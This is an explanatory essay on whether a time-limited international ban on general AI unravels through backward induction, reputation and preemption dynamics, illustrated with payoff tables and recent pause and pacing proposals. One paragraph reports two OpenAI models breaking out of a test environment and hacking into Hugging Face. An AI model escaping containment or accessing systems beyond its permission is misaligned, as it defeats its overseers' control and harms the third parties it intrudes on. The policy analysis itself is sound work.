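# Does a temporary ban on general AI unravel before it ends?

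## Bans on general AI that are meant to end

A temporary ban on general AI is an agreement to stop developing AI that can do most cognitive work at or above human level, with an end date or a maximum length written into it. No such ban is in force anywhere, but people have proposed various halts since 2023. Their usual reason is that they doubt anyone can yet align general AI, which means making it reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. They doubt even more that anyone can align superintelligence, its far stronger form. They want time to learn how, and most of them expect the halt to end one day.

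Cooperation that everyone knows will end can collapse well before then, because each party wants to be ahead when competition resumes. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, call this unraveling. It is a reason to worry about a ban that is meant to end.

Suppose two rival powers agree to halt the training of general AI for ten years. Inspectors visit the data centers, and both sides keep the rules for most of that time. In year nine, officials on each side start to think about what happens when the ban lifts. Whoever is further along then will have a head start, meaning the time by which its development leads the other's. Even a few months could matter a great deal, because the technology may speed up its own development. A government can get ahead within the rules by stocking up on chips, preparing sites and hiring staff (legal preparation),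 or it can break the ban, openly or in secret (defection). Even a government that isn't eager to cheat may do so if it is unsure what the other is doing and worries that waiting for the agreed date means starting second. If both governments expect trouble in year nine, year eight also looks less safe.

How far this worry applies to a real proposal depends a good deal on how the ban would end.

### Ways for a ban to end

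The simplest way to end a ban is to set a date. The best-known example is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. It asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Because six months was a minimum, the letter set the earliest date for resuming but no date by which the pause would end. The labs did not pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that the idea came too early, because the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time, and the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

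A ban can set dates for the parties to review it and decide whether to continue, instead of a date for lifting it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe from superintelligence built with present methods, published a draft treaty of this kind in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the parties hold a review conference every three years. Any fundamental change needs the consent of every member of an Executive Council, which at the start means the United States and China, so the ban continues if a conference is deadlocked. But either power can withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year, the other members may take steps to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the departing state must cooperate. A great power leaving the treaty might not cooperate, in which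 case either one could end the ban alone after giving the other a year's warning.

A conditional ban has no end date and lifts when someone judges that a stated condition holds. A very short example is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Finke calls the test that must be passed before a limit is raised or removed the relaxation condition. The statement has two such conditions, and its signers did not say who would judge whether either is met.

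The drafters of a ban may also agree that there should be a condition and leave the writing of it for later. MIRI's draft treaty belongs here as well as under review, and it is the most fully worked-out proposal of the lot. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They say openly that the details of lifting remain open to debate, and suggest what the conditions might include:

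- an alignment research field with a track record, over years, of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power or geopolitical stability. The last item on the list concerns who builds the technology after the ban, while the others concern what people know by then.

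The treaty's limits in the meantime are much more exact. States could not allow any training run above $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps that go into training a model), about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs above $10^{22}$ would need approval and monitoring, and any cluster of chips larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty targets superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues set the limits to stop progress before anyone builds general AI that could automate AI research, so in effect it bans general AI too. They think a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially and still not be enough, and they would rather have a treaty that could last decades and be lifted early than one that runs out.

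Finally, a proposal may set no end date. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Such a ban has no last year for the unraveling to start from, but the parties act on how long they expect the ban to last, whatever the text says. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees a collective fatalism in the AI industry, a belief that if someone can invent the technology, someone eventually will. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that for people who believe this, an indefinite pause is not practical. They would treat an indefinite ban as a temporary one with an unknown end date.

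Scher and colleagues see a version of this problem in their own plan. Leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the treaty against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. Technical progress also makes the treaty harder to maintain. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must watch would shrink at the same rate, eventually to that of ordinary consumer machines. The draft also restricts research for this reason.

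### Where things stand in late 2026

Much of the public argument in 2026 has been about slowing down, or "pacing", AI development, with bans getting less attention. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Within days, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published the day after the statement, that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies.

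The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. The statement gives no length for a slowdown, no condition for lifting it and no procedure for ending it. That is perhaps reasonable in a request for tools, but it means that more than a thousand people inside the industry have agreed on wanting a way to slow development without having to agree on when a slowdown should end.

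On September 12, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within nine hours Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI division and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that pacing was needed, and Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work. In the replies that Berkowitz (2026) quotes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, none of the three said how long a slowdown should last or what would end it.

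Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirm it, not that training stops. An extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if used well. Amodei also warned, in a passage that Berkowitz quoted, that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The slowdown therefore has an end condition of sorts, because it ends when the lead is used up.

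In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If that is roughly right, the US lead is too short to allow even one extra year, and the remaining time has to come from an agreement with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead. He argued for what is effectively a conditional ban, in which the goal should be to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

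*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November 30 essay Lifland was answering, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined principles for legislation instead. One principle is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Each model would have its own waiting period, so companies would not all resume on the same day. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. In early December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause of frontier development if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China. That is a condition for starting a pause, not for ending one.

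### The game the parties are playing

Game theory makes the worry about year nine precise enough to check. The players here are two powers or two companies, and each chooses an action, either to comply with the ban or to race. Each combination of actions gives each player a payoff, a number for how good the result is for that player overall. The units are arbitrary. Each cell in the table below lists party A's payoff first.

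| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 for complying and 5 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for complying and 1 for racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and since the table is symmetric, so does B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both complied. Both racing is the only equilibrium in this table, meaning the only combination of actions from which no player gains by changing their own action alone. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma.

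Commentators used the term "prisoner's dilemma" throughout the summer and autumn of 2026. Martin, for instance, thinks the AI companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. But in a real prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will comply. In the table, A then gets 5 for racing and only 3 for complying. Assurance would be enough if a lone racer would probably lose control of what it built, so that winning the race was worth 2 instead of 5. Complying would then be A's best reply to a B that complies, and both complying would be an equilibrium. Both racing would still be an equilibrium too, because a party that complies alone gets 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt.

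Which of the two games describes AI depends largely on what people believe about alignment. The 5 belongs in the table for someone who thinks the winner would control the superintelligence and the loser would live under it, but not for someone who agrees with MIRI that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The two governments could also disagree about this, in which case they would be playing different games. A ban is harder to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma, so that game is the better test of one.

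The table also simplifies by treating both sides the same. China is behind, and Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that it will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If a ban freezes the ranking, 3 may be too high a value for the party that is behind.

A ban also runs for years, and the parties choose repeatedly whether to comply, so it is a repeated game. The table above shows the single round that repeats, called the stage game. Repetition lets each player respond to what the other did before. One blunt strategy is to comply as long as the other side does, and to race forever after any defection. Against a rival using this strategy, a party that keeps complying gets 3 every round, while a party that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that.

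Which of these is worth more depends on how much the future counts. Discounting is the practice of giving later payoffs less weight, and the discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. A payoff two rounds away counts $\delta^2$, and so on. A low $\delta$ can reflect impatience, or a real chance that the game will be over by then. Complying forever is worth $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = 3/(1-\delta)$. Defecting now is worth $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Complying is at least as good when

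$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

and multiplying through by $1-\delta$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 4\delta$, or $\delta \ge 1/2$. With these payoffs, then, two parties can sustain a ban if each gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. At $\delta = 0.9$ it is not close: complying is worth 30 and defecting 14. Even so, nothing forces the good outcome. If each side expects the other to race in every round, racing is still the best reply, however patient they are.

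A defector gets the payoff of 5 only until the other side notices and responds, so a round lasts as long as the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and that response. Faster detection can therefore lead even an impatient government to comply. For example, a government might give next year a weight of only 0.4. If a violation takes a year to detect, $\delta$ is 0.4 and the government defects. If inspectors catch violations within a month, $\delta$ is the twelfth root of 0.4, about 0.93, and the same government complies.

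All of this assumes that each side can always respond to a defection in a later round. If one side defects in the last round of a ten-year ban, the other has no later round in which to respond, and both sides know this from the day they sign.

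## Backward induction from a known end date

If each year of the ten-year ban is a round, backward induction starts with round ten. Neither side can be punished later for what it does in that round, so only that year's payoffs matter, and the game is the single-round prisoner's dilemma. Both sides race, whatever they did in the previous nine years, and each gets 1.

In round nine both sides know this. Whatever they do now, round ten will bring each of them 1 more, so the choice in round nine is the original table with 1 added to every payoff:

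| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Adding the same number to every cell doesn't change which action is better. A still gains 2 by racing if B complies and 1 if B races, and the same holds for B, so both sides race in round nine as well. Round eight is the original table plus 2, round seven is the table plus 3, and so on back to round one, which is the table plus 9. Both sides therefore race from the day they sign, and each collects 10 over the ten years instead of the 30 it would have collected if both had complied throughout.

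Backward induction solves a game like this from its last move to its first, assuming best play at every later step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the strict result that racing at every point is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that are best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. The ban also fails under weaker definitions of equilibrium. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) points out that these definitions allow plans to cooperate in situations that never arise, but the players still race throughout.

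An endless ban has no last round from which to start backward induction, so the threat to race forever after a violation can sustain the ban if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Patience can't prevent a ban with a known end from unraveling, because the ten-round proof holds even without discounting. The same proof would work for a hundred or a thousand rounds.

A maximum length has the same effect as a fixed end date. If both sides know that the ban cannot outlast ten years, they know what they would do in year ten if it lasted that long, and they can reason backward from there. But the maximum length must be common knowledge, and Neyman shows in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a very small departure from common knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible.

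Leaving out the end date does not guarantee compliance either. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) constructs an endless prisoner's dilemma in which the weight players give the next round starts high and gradually falls towards 0.5. If the payoffs make cooperation require a weight of 0.6, the players never cooperate, because they foresee that the weight will eventually be too low. If defection is slightly less tempting, so that a weight of 0.5 is enough, they can cooperate throughout.

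### The chain store

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the argument in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* and, like many readers since, found its advice hard to accept. The best-known version is the economist Reinhard Selten's story about a chain store and its potential competitors, which he described in a working paper, *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974), and published in a journal in 1978.

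A chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local merchant decides whether to open a rival shop. If the merchant does, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market. The twentieth merchant knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not deter them, and the chain shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. The chain therefore never fights and every merchant enters, even though common sense suggests fighting the first few rivals to keep the rest away.

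Selten accepted the logic but did not expect well-informed people to behave this way. He proposed a theory of limited rationality in which people make decisions at several levels, so someone can see the rational solution and still not act on it. Trockel (1986) describes the credibility of threats as the crucial point in the debate that followed.

A ban on general AI needs credible threats too. Suppose a great power has promised sanctions against any country that hosts a forbidden training run, and the sanctions hurt its own exporters. Early in the ban, it may accept that cost to show other countries that it will carry out its threats. In the last year it has little reason to, and a country thinking of breaking the ban can foresee this.

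The argument rests on four premises: racing is the only equilibrium of the last round; each side is known to care only about its own payoffs; each side takes every gain, however small; and each side knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. There are reasons to doubt each premise for a real ban, and theorists have also disagreed about whether the last one leads to the conclusion.

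### A last round in which compliance can pay

In the original table, a party that races alone gets 5. Suppose, though, that racing to build general AI risks an accident that harms both sides equally, whoever causes it, and that the expected cost to each is 3. Subtracting 3 from every outcome in which anyone races gives a different game:

| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
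| **A races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

A now does better by complying if B complies, but still does better by racing if B races. Round ten therefore has two equilibria, both comply or both race, and the induction fails at its first step. Two governments that expect each other to comply will keep the ban through its last day, even without a threat of punishment.

This requires an accident cost above 2, and the ban is fragile if the cost is only slightly higher. Suppose the cost is 2.5 and A, knowing nothing about B's intentions, gives each of B's actions even odds. Racing earns A either 2.5 or −1.5, which averages 0.5. Complying earns 3 or −2.5, which averages 0.25, so A races. Game theorists call racing the risk-dominant equilibrium in this case. The two averages are equal at a cost of 3, and complying has the higher average only above that.

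A second equilibrium in the last round can also protect the earlier rounds. In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1985) studied games in which every player gets different payoffs in at least two equilibria of the single round. They proved that, under weak further conditions, players in a long enough game can sustain almost any possible average outcome that gives each player more than the others could force it down to. The players do this by making the choice of equilibrium in the final rounds depend on how everyone behaved earlier.

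For example, suppose that the accident cost applies only in year ten, because by then algorithms have improved so much that a hurried project could produce general AI. The first nine years are still the original prisoner's dilemma, but year ten has two equilibria, one in which both sides comply and one in which both race. Both sides can therefore plan to comply as long as nobody has raced, and otherwise to race for the rest of the ban. A government that races in year nine gains 2 at once, but in year ten it gets −2 instead of 3. With these payoffs, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to make compliance worthwhile in every year, the same as in the endless game.

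In their 1998 paper, Benoît and Krishna treat every repeated game as a finite number of rounds followed by an "end-game" of unspecified form. They argue that cooperation depends much less on the length of the game than on whether the players still have enough to lose in the end-game. For a ban, the end-game is whatever happens after it lifts, which the ten-year model leaves out. If a violator would lose more than 2 in the following years, for instance because other countries shut it out of trade or of a shared AI project, it has a reason to comply to the end even in the original prisoner's dilemma.

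Such threats do not deter cheating if both sides expect to forgive each other, and they have a reason to forgive. If one side cheats in year nine of the example, both sides would still be better off complying in year ten, which gives them 3 each instead of −2.

A ban with many members may not need every member to have something at stake in the last round. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that it is enough for one player to have two different equilibrium payoffs, if the threat of losing the better one can get that player to act in ways that matter to a second player, who can then be influenced to act in ways that matter to a third, and so on until every player is included. A small country with nothing to gain or lose directly in year ten might still comply, because larger countries can treat it well or badly.

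Racing is the only equilibrium unless both governments fear the accident. If only A fears it, B races in round ten whatever A does, A's best reply is to race too, and the ban unravels as before. Even when both fear it, a government will comply only if it is reasonably sure that the other shares its fear, because complying alone is the worst outcome in the table.

If researchers make good progress on alignment during the ban, the expected loss from an accident falls as the end date approaches, and once it drops below 2, the prisoner's dilemma returns. So a ban that achieves its purpose is more vulnerable to unraveling in its last year than one that produces no such progress.

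The assumption is more realistic for companies than for governments. A company that wins the race keeps much of the profit, while most of the harm from an accident falls on people outside it. So the loss from an accident in the company's own table may be small even if its managers believe the danger to the world is large.

### A small doubt about the other side

The proof also requires each side to be certain that the other is purely self-interested. In a model by Kreps and colleagues, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other is not self-interested and can only play tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. That small chance is enough to sustain cooperation until near the end of a long game.

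The reasoning is easiest to follow with a slightly harsher character than the tit-for-tat player. Say that A thinks there is a probability $q$ that B is *committed*: B will keep the ban for as long as A does, perhaps because its own laws require it, and will race forever if A breaks it. A can comply until B races, and race from then on. Against a committed B, this earns 3 a year, or 30 in total. Against a self-interested B, the worst that can happen is that B races in the first year, which leaves A with 0 and then 1 a year for nine years. A's expected total is therefore at least

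$$30q + 9(1-q) = 9 + 21q.$$

If A races immediately, it gets at most 5 in the first year and 1 in each of the next nine, for a total of at most 14. Complying is better if $q$ is above 5/21, or about 24 percent. In a ban of a hundred rounds, the threshold falls to about 2.5 percent. A can lose only once from trusting the wrong partner but gains from the right one in every round, so it needs less trust to comply with a longer ban.

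If a self-interested B races, A learns that B isn't committed, and both sides race for the rest of the ban. If B complies, A can't tell it apart from a committed party and has reason to keep complying. B therefore complies until so little time is left that its reputation is worth less than the gain from racing. Because B complies for most of the ban, the worst case in the calculation above becomes unlikely, and A has reason to start complying even if the chance that B is committed is much lower than 24 percent.

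Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone races has an upper limit, which depends on the size of the doubt and not on the length of the game. They say themselves that their limits are loose. With the payoffs used here and a doubt of 10 percent, their formula guarantees B's good behavior only while more than 62 rounds remain, which is no help in a ten-round ban. Solving the game exactly, with a committed B that never forgives and no discounting, gives more useful numbers:

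| Chance, in A's view, that B is committed | Final rounds in which a self-interested B may race |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | last 8 |
| 10 percent | last 6 |
| 20 percent | last 4 |
| 45 percent | last 2 |

Each of these rounds lasts only as long as the detection lag, which is the time inspectors need to catch a violation and respond. With a 10 percent doubt, the last six years of a ten-year ban are in danger if the lag is a year, but only the last six months if it is a month. Faster inspections therefore help a dated ban by shortening this period, as well as by making each violation less profitable.

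The doubt can also be indirect. Suppose A knows that B is self-interested, but B isn't sure that A knows. B then acts like a committed party, hoping to convince A, and A pretends to be convinced because A gains by doing so. Kreps and colleagues show that even with more layers of this kind, cooperation until near the end stays rational as long as B's self-interest is not common knowledge.

Their second model is closer to the case of AI. Each side thinks the other might prefer mutual compliance to racing alone, as a government would if it thought it could lose control of what it built. In one equilibrium, both sides comply until the last few rounds. But both sides must have this doubt. If everyone knows that A would race in the last round, B will race in that round too, even if it prefers mutual compliance, because it doesn't want to comply alone. By backward induction, both sides then race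 in every earlier round as well. Cooperation also needs what Kreps and colleagues call "boot-strapping", meaning that each side complies only if it expects the other to, so the same game also has equilibria without lasting cooperation.

Doubt about only the last few years is enough to stop the unravelling. In a theorem by Benoît and Krishna, each player has a small chance of not caring about the outcome, and this uncertainty enters only towards the end of the game. They remark that the model allows for "senility" where earlier ones allowed for irrationality. A ten-year ban would obviously involve such doubt, because the officials who sign it can't know who will govern either country in year ten.

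Real governments are rarely certain about each other's motives, so the proof's premise that they are certain is probably false for most pairs. But uncertainty can also weaken the ban, because a government that suspects its rival will race in secret no matter what has less reason to comply. Reputation also depends on what the other side can see, so if B can race covertly, it can gain from racing and still keep its reputation for complying.

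Openness inside a country can have the opposite effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individual people because they may have to deliberate in public before they act. Inspectors find it easier to work in an open country, but a self-interested government will struggle to pass for a committed one if its legislature has openly debated racing in year ten.

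### Gains too small to take

Another way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to assume that the parties don't pursue every small gain. Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, studied firms that limit their output to keep prices up in an industry with a known lifetime. If the firms always chose their best reply, the cartel would unravel like any other agreement with a known end date. Radner assumed instead that they are satisfied with a reply close to the best one.

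In the ten-round ban, a government whose rival complies until someone races does best by complying for nine rounds and racing in the tenth. Its total payoff is then 32 instead of 30, an average gain of 0.2 per round. In a hundred-round ban, racing only in the last round yields 302 instead of 300, an average gain of 0.02 per round. If both governments ignore gains this small, both will comply to the end.

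In Radner's model, if the industry lasts a long time relative to the number of firms, there are equilibria in which the cartel survives for any given period. If there are many firms and little time, every equilibrium is close to ordinary competition. By analogy, this kind of tolerance could help a ban between two great powers more than a short agreement among dozens of companies.

Averages can be misleading here. A player decides whether to race in the last round, when the choice is between 3 and 5, so a gain of 2 matters even though it is small compared with 300. Benoît and Krishna similarly object that what a player gives up by not taking its best reply may be small relative to the whole game but large relative to what is left near the end. Whoever races in the last year of a ban on general AI is hoping for a lead in a technology that could speed up its own development. Few governments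 that believe this is possible would consider such a lead negligible. Radner's result fits minor temptations better, such as running a cluster slightly above the permitted size.

### How much each side must know about the other

The proof needs more mutual knowledge for earlier rounds. To race in round ten, A only has to understand its own payoffs. To race in round nine, A must also know that B is rational and so will race in round ten whatever happens. To race in round eight, A must know that B will race in round nine, so it must know that B knows that A is rational. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge, so round one requires nine. Common knowledge of rationality means that both sides have all the layers, without limit.

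Some philosophers and economists doubt that anyone could be in this position. *Backward induction in games* (Rabinowicz 2000) lists *The Backward Induction Paradox* (Pettit and Sugden 1989) among the critiques that find the assumptions behind backward induction implausible or even incoherent. Sugden (1991) later explained the objection with a simple centipede game.

In this game, A can stop at once, leaving both players with nothing, or pay £1 so that B receives £10. B can then stop, or pay £1 so that A receives £10. Finally, A can stop, or pay another £1 so that B receives another £10. A would be foolish to make the last payment. Knowing this, B would keep the first £10 and stop. Knowing that, A stops immediately with nothing, although each player would have £9 if both had paid once.

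If A pays the first pound anyway, B has seen a move that a rational player was not supposed to make, and may reasonably conclude that A is irrational and might make the last payment too. If B thinks the chance of this is above 10 percent, B does better by paying. And if A expects B to think so, paying the first pound was rational. Backward induction therefore works only if B still puts the chance at 10 percent or lower after seeing A pay. Sugden objects that players can't work out what to expect from an irrational player just by assuming that players are rational.

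The same difficulty arises in the ban, and it gets worse with time. Suppose both governments have complied for nine years. According to the induction, each should still be sure the other will race in year ten, because a rational government would. But a rational government would also have raced in each of the previous nine years, and the other government did not.

Robert Aumann takes the other side of the dispute. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), he proves that if the players in a game of perfect information have common knowledge of rationality, they will reach the outcome that backward induction predicts. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), he calls the critics' argument unsound and shows that, for the centipede game, one can avoid the question of how players would respond to an impossible move.

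The 1998 proof starts from the last point that play could reach. Unless this is the first move, another player moves just before it. That player knows that the game will go no further than the next move, and would do better by stopping now. A rational player would therefore have stopped, which contradicts the assumption that play could reach the later point. So the game must end at the first move. The proof does not require assumptions about what a rational player would do after an irrational act.

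Binmore, an early critic, replied that rational players would not necessarily follow their backward-induction strategies once someone had departed from them. He later moved some way towards Aumann, arguing in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had meanwhile proved the opposite of Aumann's theorem. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) traces the disagreement to the phrase "if the player were to reach this point, the player would choose rationally", which Aumann and Stalnaker read differently. In Halpern's model both theorems are true, each under its own assumptions.

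The mathematics is not really in dispute, but it is hard to see how two governments could ever satisfy Aumann's assumptions. For Aumann, knowledge means absolute certainty, and even a belief held with probability one does not count. The 1995 theorem also covers only games of perfect information, in which players move in turn and see every earlier move. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is not such a game, because both sides choose at the same time in each round. Covert projects would take a real ban even further from perfect information.

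Without common knowledge of rationality, the proof no longer shows that the parties must race from the first year. But the ban could still unravel in years eight, nine and ten if both governments reason two or three steps ahead, because unraveling the last few years requires only a few layers of knowledge. Intelligence agencies are used to asking what the other side thinks its opponent will do. The early years are less likely to unravel, because hardly anyone would break a ban in year one on the strength of nine nested beliefs about year ten.

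The economist Ariel Rubinstein goes further, holding that people generally perceive even a short game with a known end as endless. Benoît and Krishna find it hard to believe that otherwise rational players would do this. They also point out that this view would not explain why players in experiments typically change their behavior near the end.

Officials planning for year nine would more likely use something like the method recommended by Rosenthal (1981), who invented the centipede game. They would assign a probability to each later choice by the other side and then work backwards. A intends to race in round ten, which earns it 5 if B complies and 1 if B races, so each percentage point added to the chance that B complies is worth 0.04 to A. Complying in round nine lowers A's payoff by 2 if B also complies. Ignoring discounting, A should therefore comply in round nine if it thinks this makes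 B at least 50 percentage points more likely to comply in round ten. An analyst who looks at nine quiet years may well think it does, until satellite pictures show B building new power stations next to its data centers.

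## Starting early to gain a head start

In the repeated game, the two sides start each round as equals, even if one of them raced alone in the round before. A six-month lead in AI may instead grow, because better AI speeds up further research, and a large enough lead may end the contest. Each side then has to decide when to start, and would like to start slightly before the other.

### When a lead ends the contest

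Some critics of a pause think this defeats repeated-game cooperation altogether. They describe superintelligence as an absorbing state, a term from probability theory for a state that a process never leaves once it enters. The first country to build superintelligence could gain control that no rival can undo, and there would be no later round in which to punish it. The argument holds even if the winner isn't all-powerful, as long as the leader keeps pulling away beyond some level of capability until its rivals give up.

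With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, complying forever is worth 30 and defecting 14. Suppose now that a defector has a probability $s$ of reaching a decisive lead before the response comes, and that it then gets 5 in every round instead of 1. A decisive lead is worth $5/(1-0.9) = 50$, so defecting is worth

$$50s + 14(1-s) = 14 + 36s,$$

which is more than 30 once $s$ is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. More patience hardly helps. For any discount factor $\delta$ of at least 0.5 the threshold is $1 - 1/(2\delta)$, which never rises above one half.

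Patient players can cooperate in a game that is certain to end some day, such as one with a 5 percent chance of ending after each round, as long as the next round matters enough to them. The critics are therefore mistaken when they claim, as they sometimes do, that cooperation needs a positive chance of the game going on forever. The main problem with a temporary ban is that a player can choose to end the game and profit by doing so.

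The critics argue that governments would start cheating now rather than wait until the ban is about to end. Each secret advance brings a government closer to a decisive lead, so once it starts cheating, it has more and more reason to continue. Its rivals know this, and the longer the ban lasts, the more likely they think it is that someone has already started, until each of them decides to start immediately. The critics also doubt that inspectors could catch a violation in time, since forbidden research may look like ordinary AI work or safety research until it succeeds.

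The obvious reply is that the winner may lose control of its AI, and then nobody gets the 50. If a defector is sure to finish first but has a probability $q$ of losing control and getting nothing, defecting is worth $50(1-q)$, which is less than the 30 from complying when $q$ is above 40 percent. If losing control is worse than getting nothing, a smaller $q$ is enough to make complying the better choice. People who make this reply also think verification is easier than the critics allow, because inspectors could watch chip factories and giant data centers instead of trying to interpret research. The critics answer that the danger comes from what the AI can do, and a better method might produce an equally capable AI with fewer chips. They add that a ban leaves development to reckless governments, since the ones most willing to break it are those that think $q$ is small.

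The reply about unsafe winners is good as long as a government expects its rival to keep the ban, because the 30 is available only in that case. A government that expects its rival to start next month has to choose between going first and going second, and it faces the danger either way.

### Preemption games

Economists call this kind of contest a preemption game. Each player chooses when to act, and acting first brings an advantage. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Suppose adoption gets cheaper with time, so two rival firms would both benefit from waiting, but the first to adopt takes business from the other. If both plan to adopt in year ten, either would gain by adopting a little earlier. The other foresees this and plans to adopt earlier still. With two firms, the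 date stops moving only when adopting first has become so expensive that it is worth no more than adopting second, so the threat of preemption eliminates the whole advantage of being first.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception. If a firm gains little enough by adopting before its rival, it is an equilibrium for both firms to adopt late. A ban on general AI is an agreement to adopt late, so it is more likely to last if a short head start is worth little.

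A head start could be worth a lot. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start is enough to keep rivals out of a patent race. This depends on whether the firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. In AI, it might do so by stealing a model or finding a better method. Leapfrogging is probably harder if the leader's AI is already doing the leader's research.

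One would expect a shared danger to make everyone more careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no effect on the decision to go first. Two powers are racing to deploy general AI that is worth $V$ to the winner and nothing to the loser. It costs $I$ to deploy and is aligned with probability $\pi$. If it is misaligned, both sides suffer a loss of $D$. The expected payoffs are

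$$\text{going first: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{going second: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected gain from deploying first rather than second is $\pi V - I$. This doesn't depend on $D$, the harm from a catastrophe, so making the catastrophe ten times worse changes neither side's choice. If $V$ is 100, $\pi$ is one half, $I$ is 10 and $D$ is 200, the first to deploy can expect to lose 60 and the second to lose 100, so both prefer to go first, even though both would rather not race at all.

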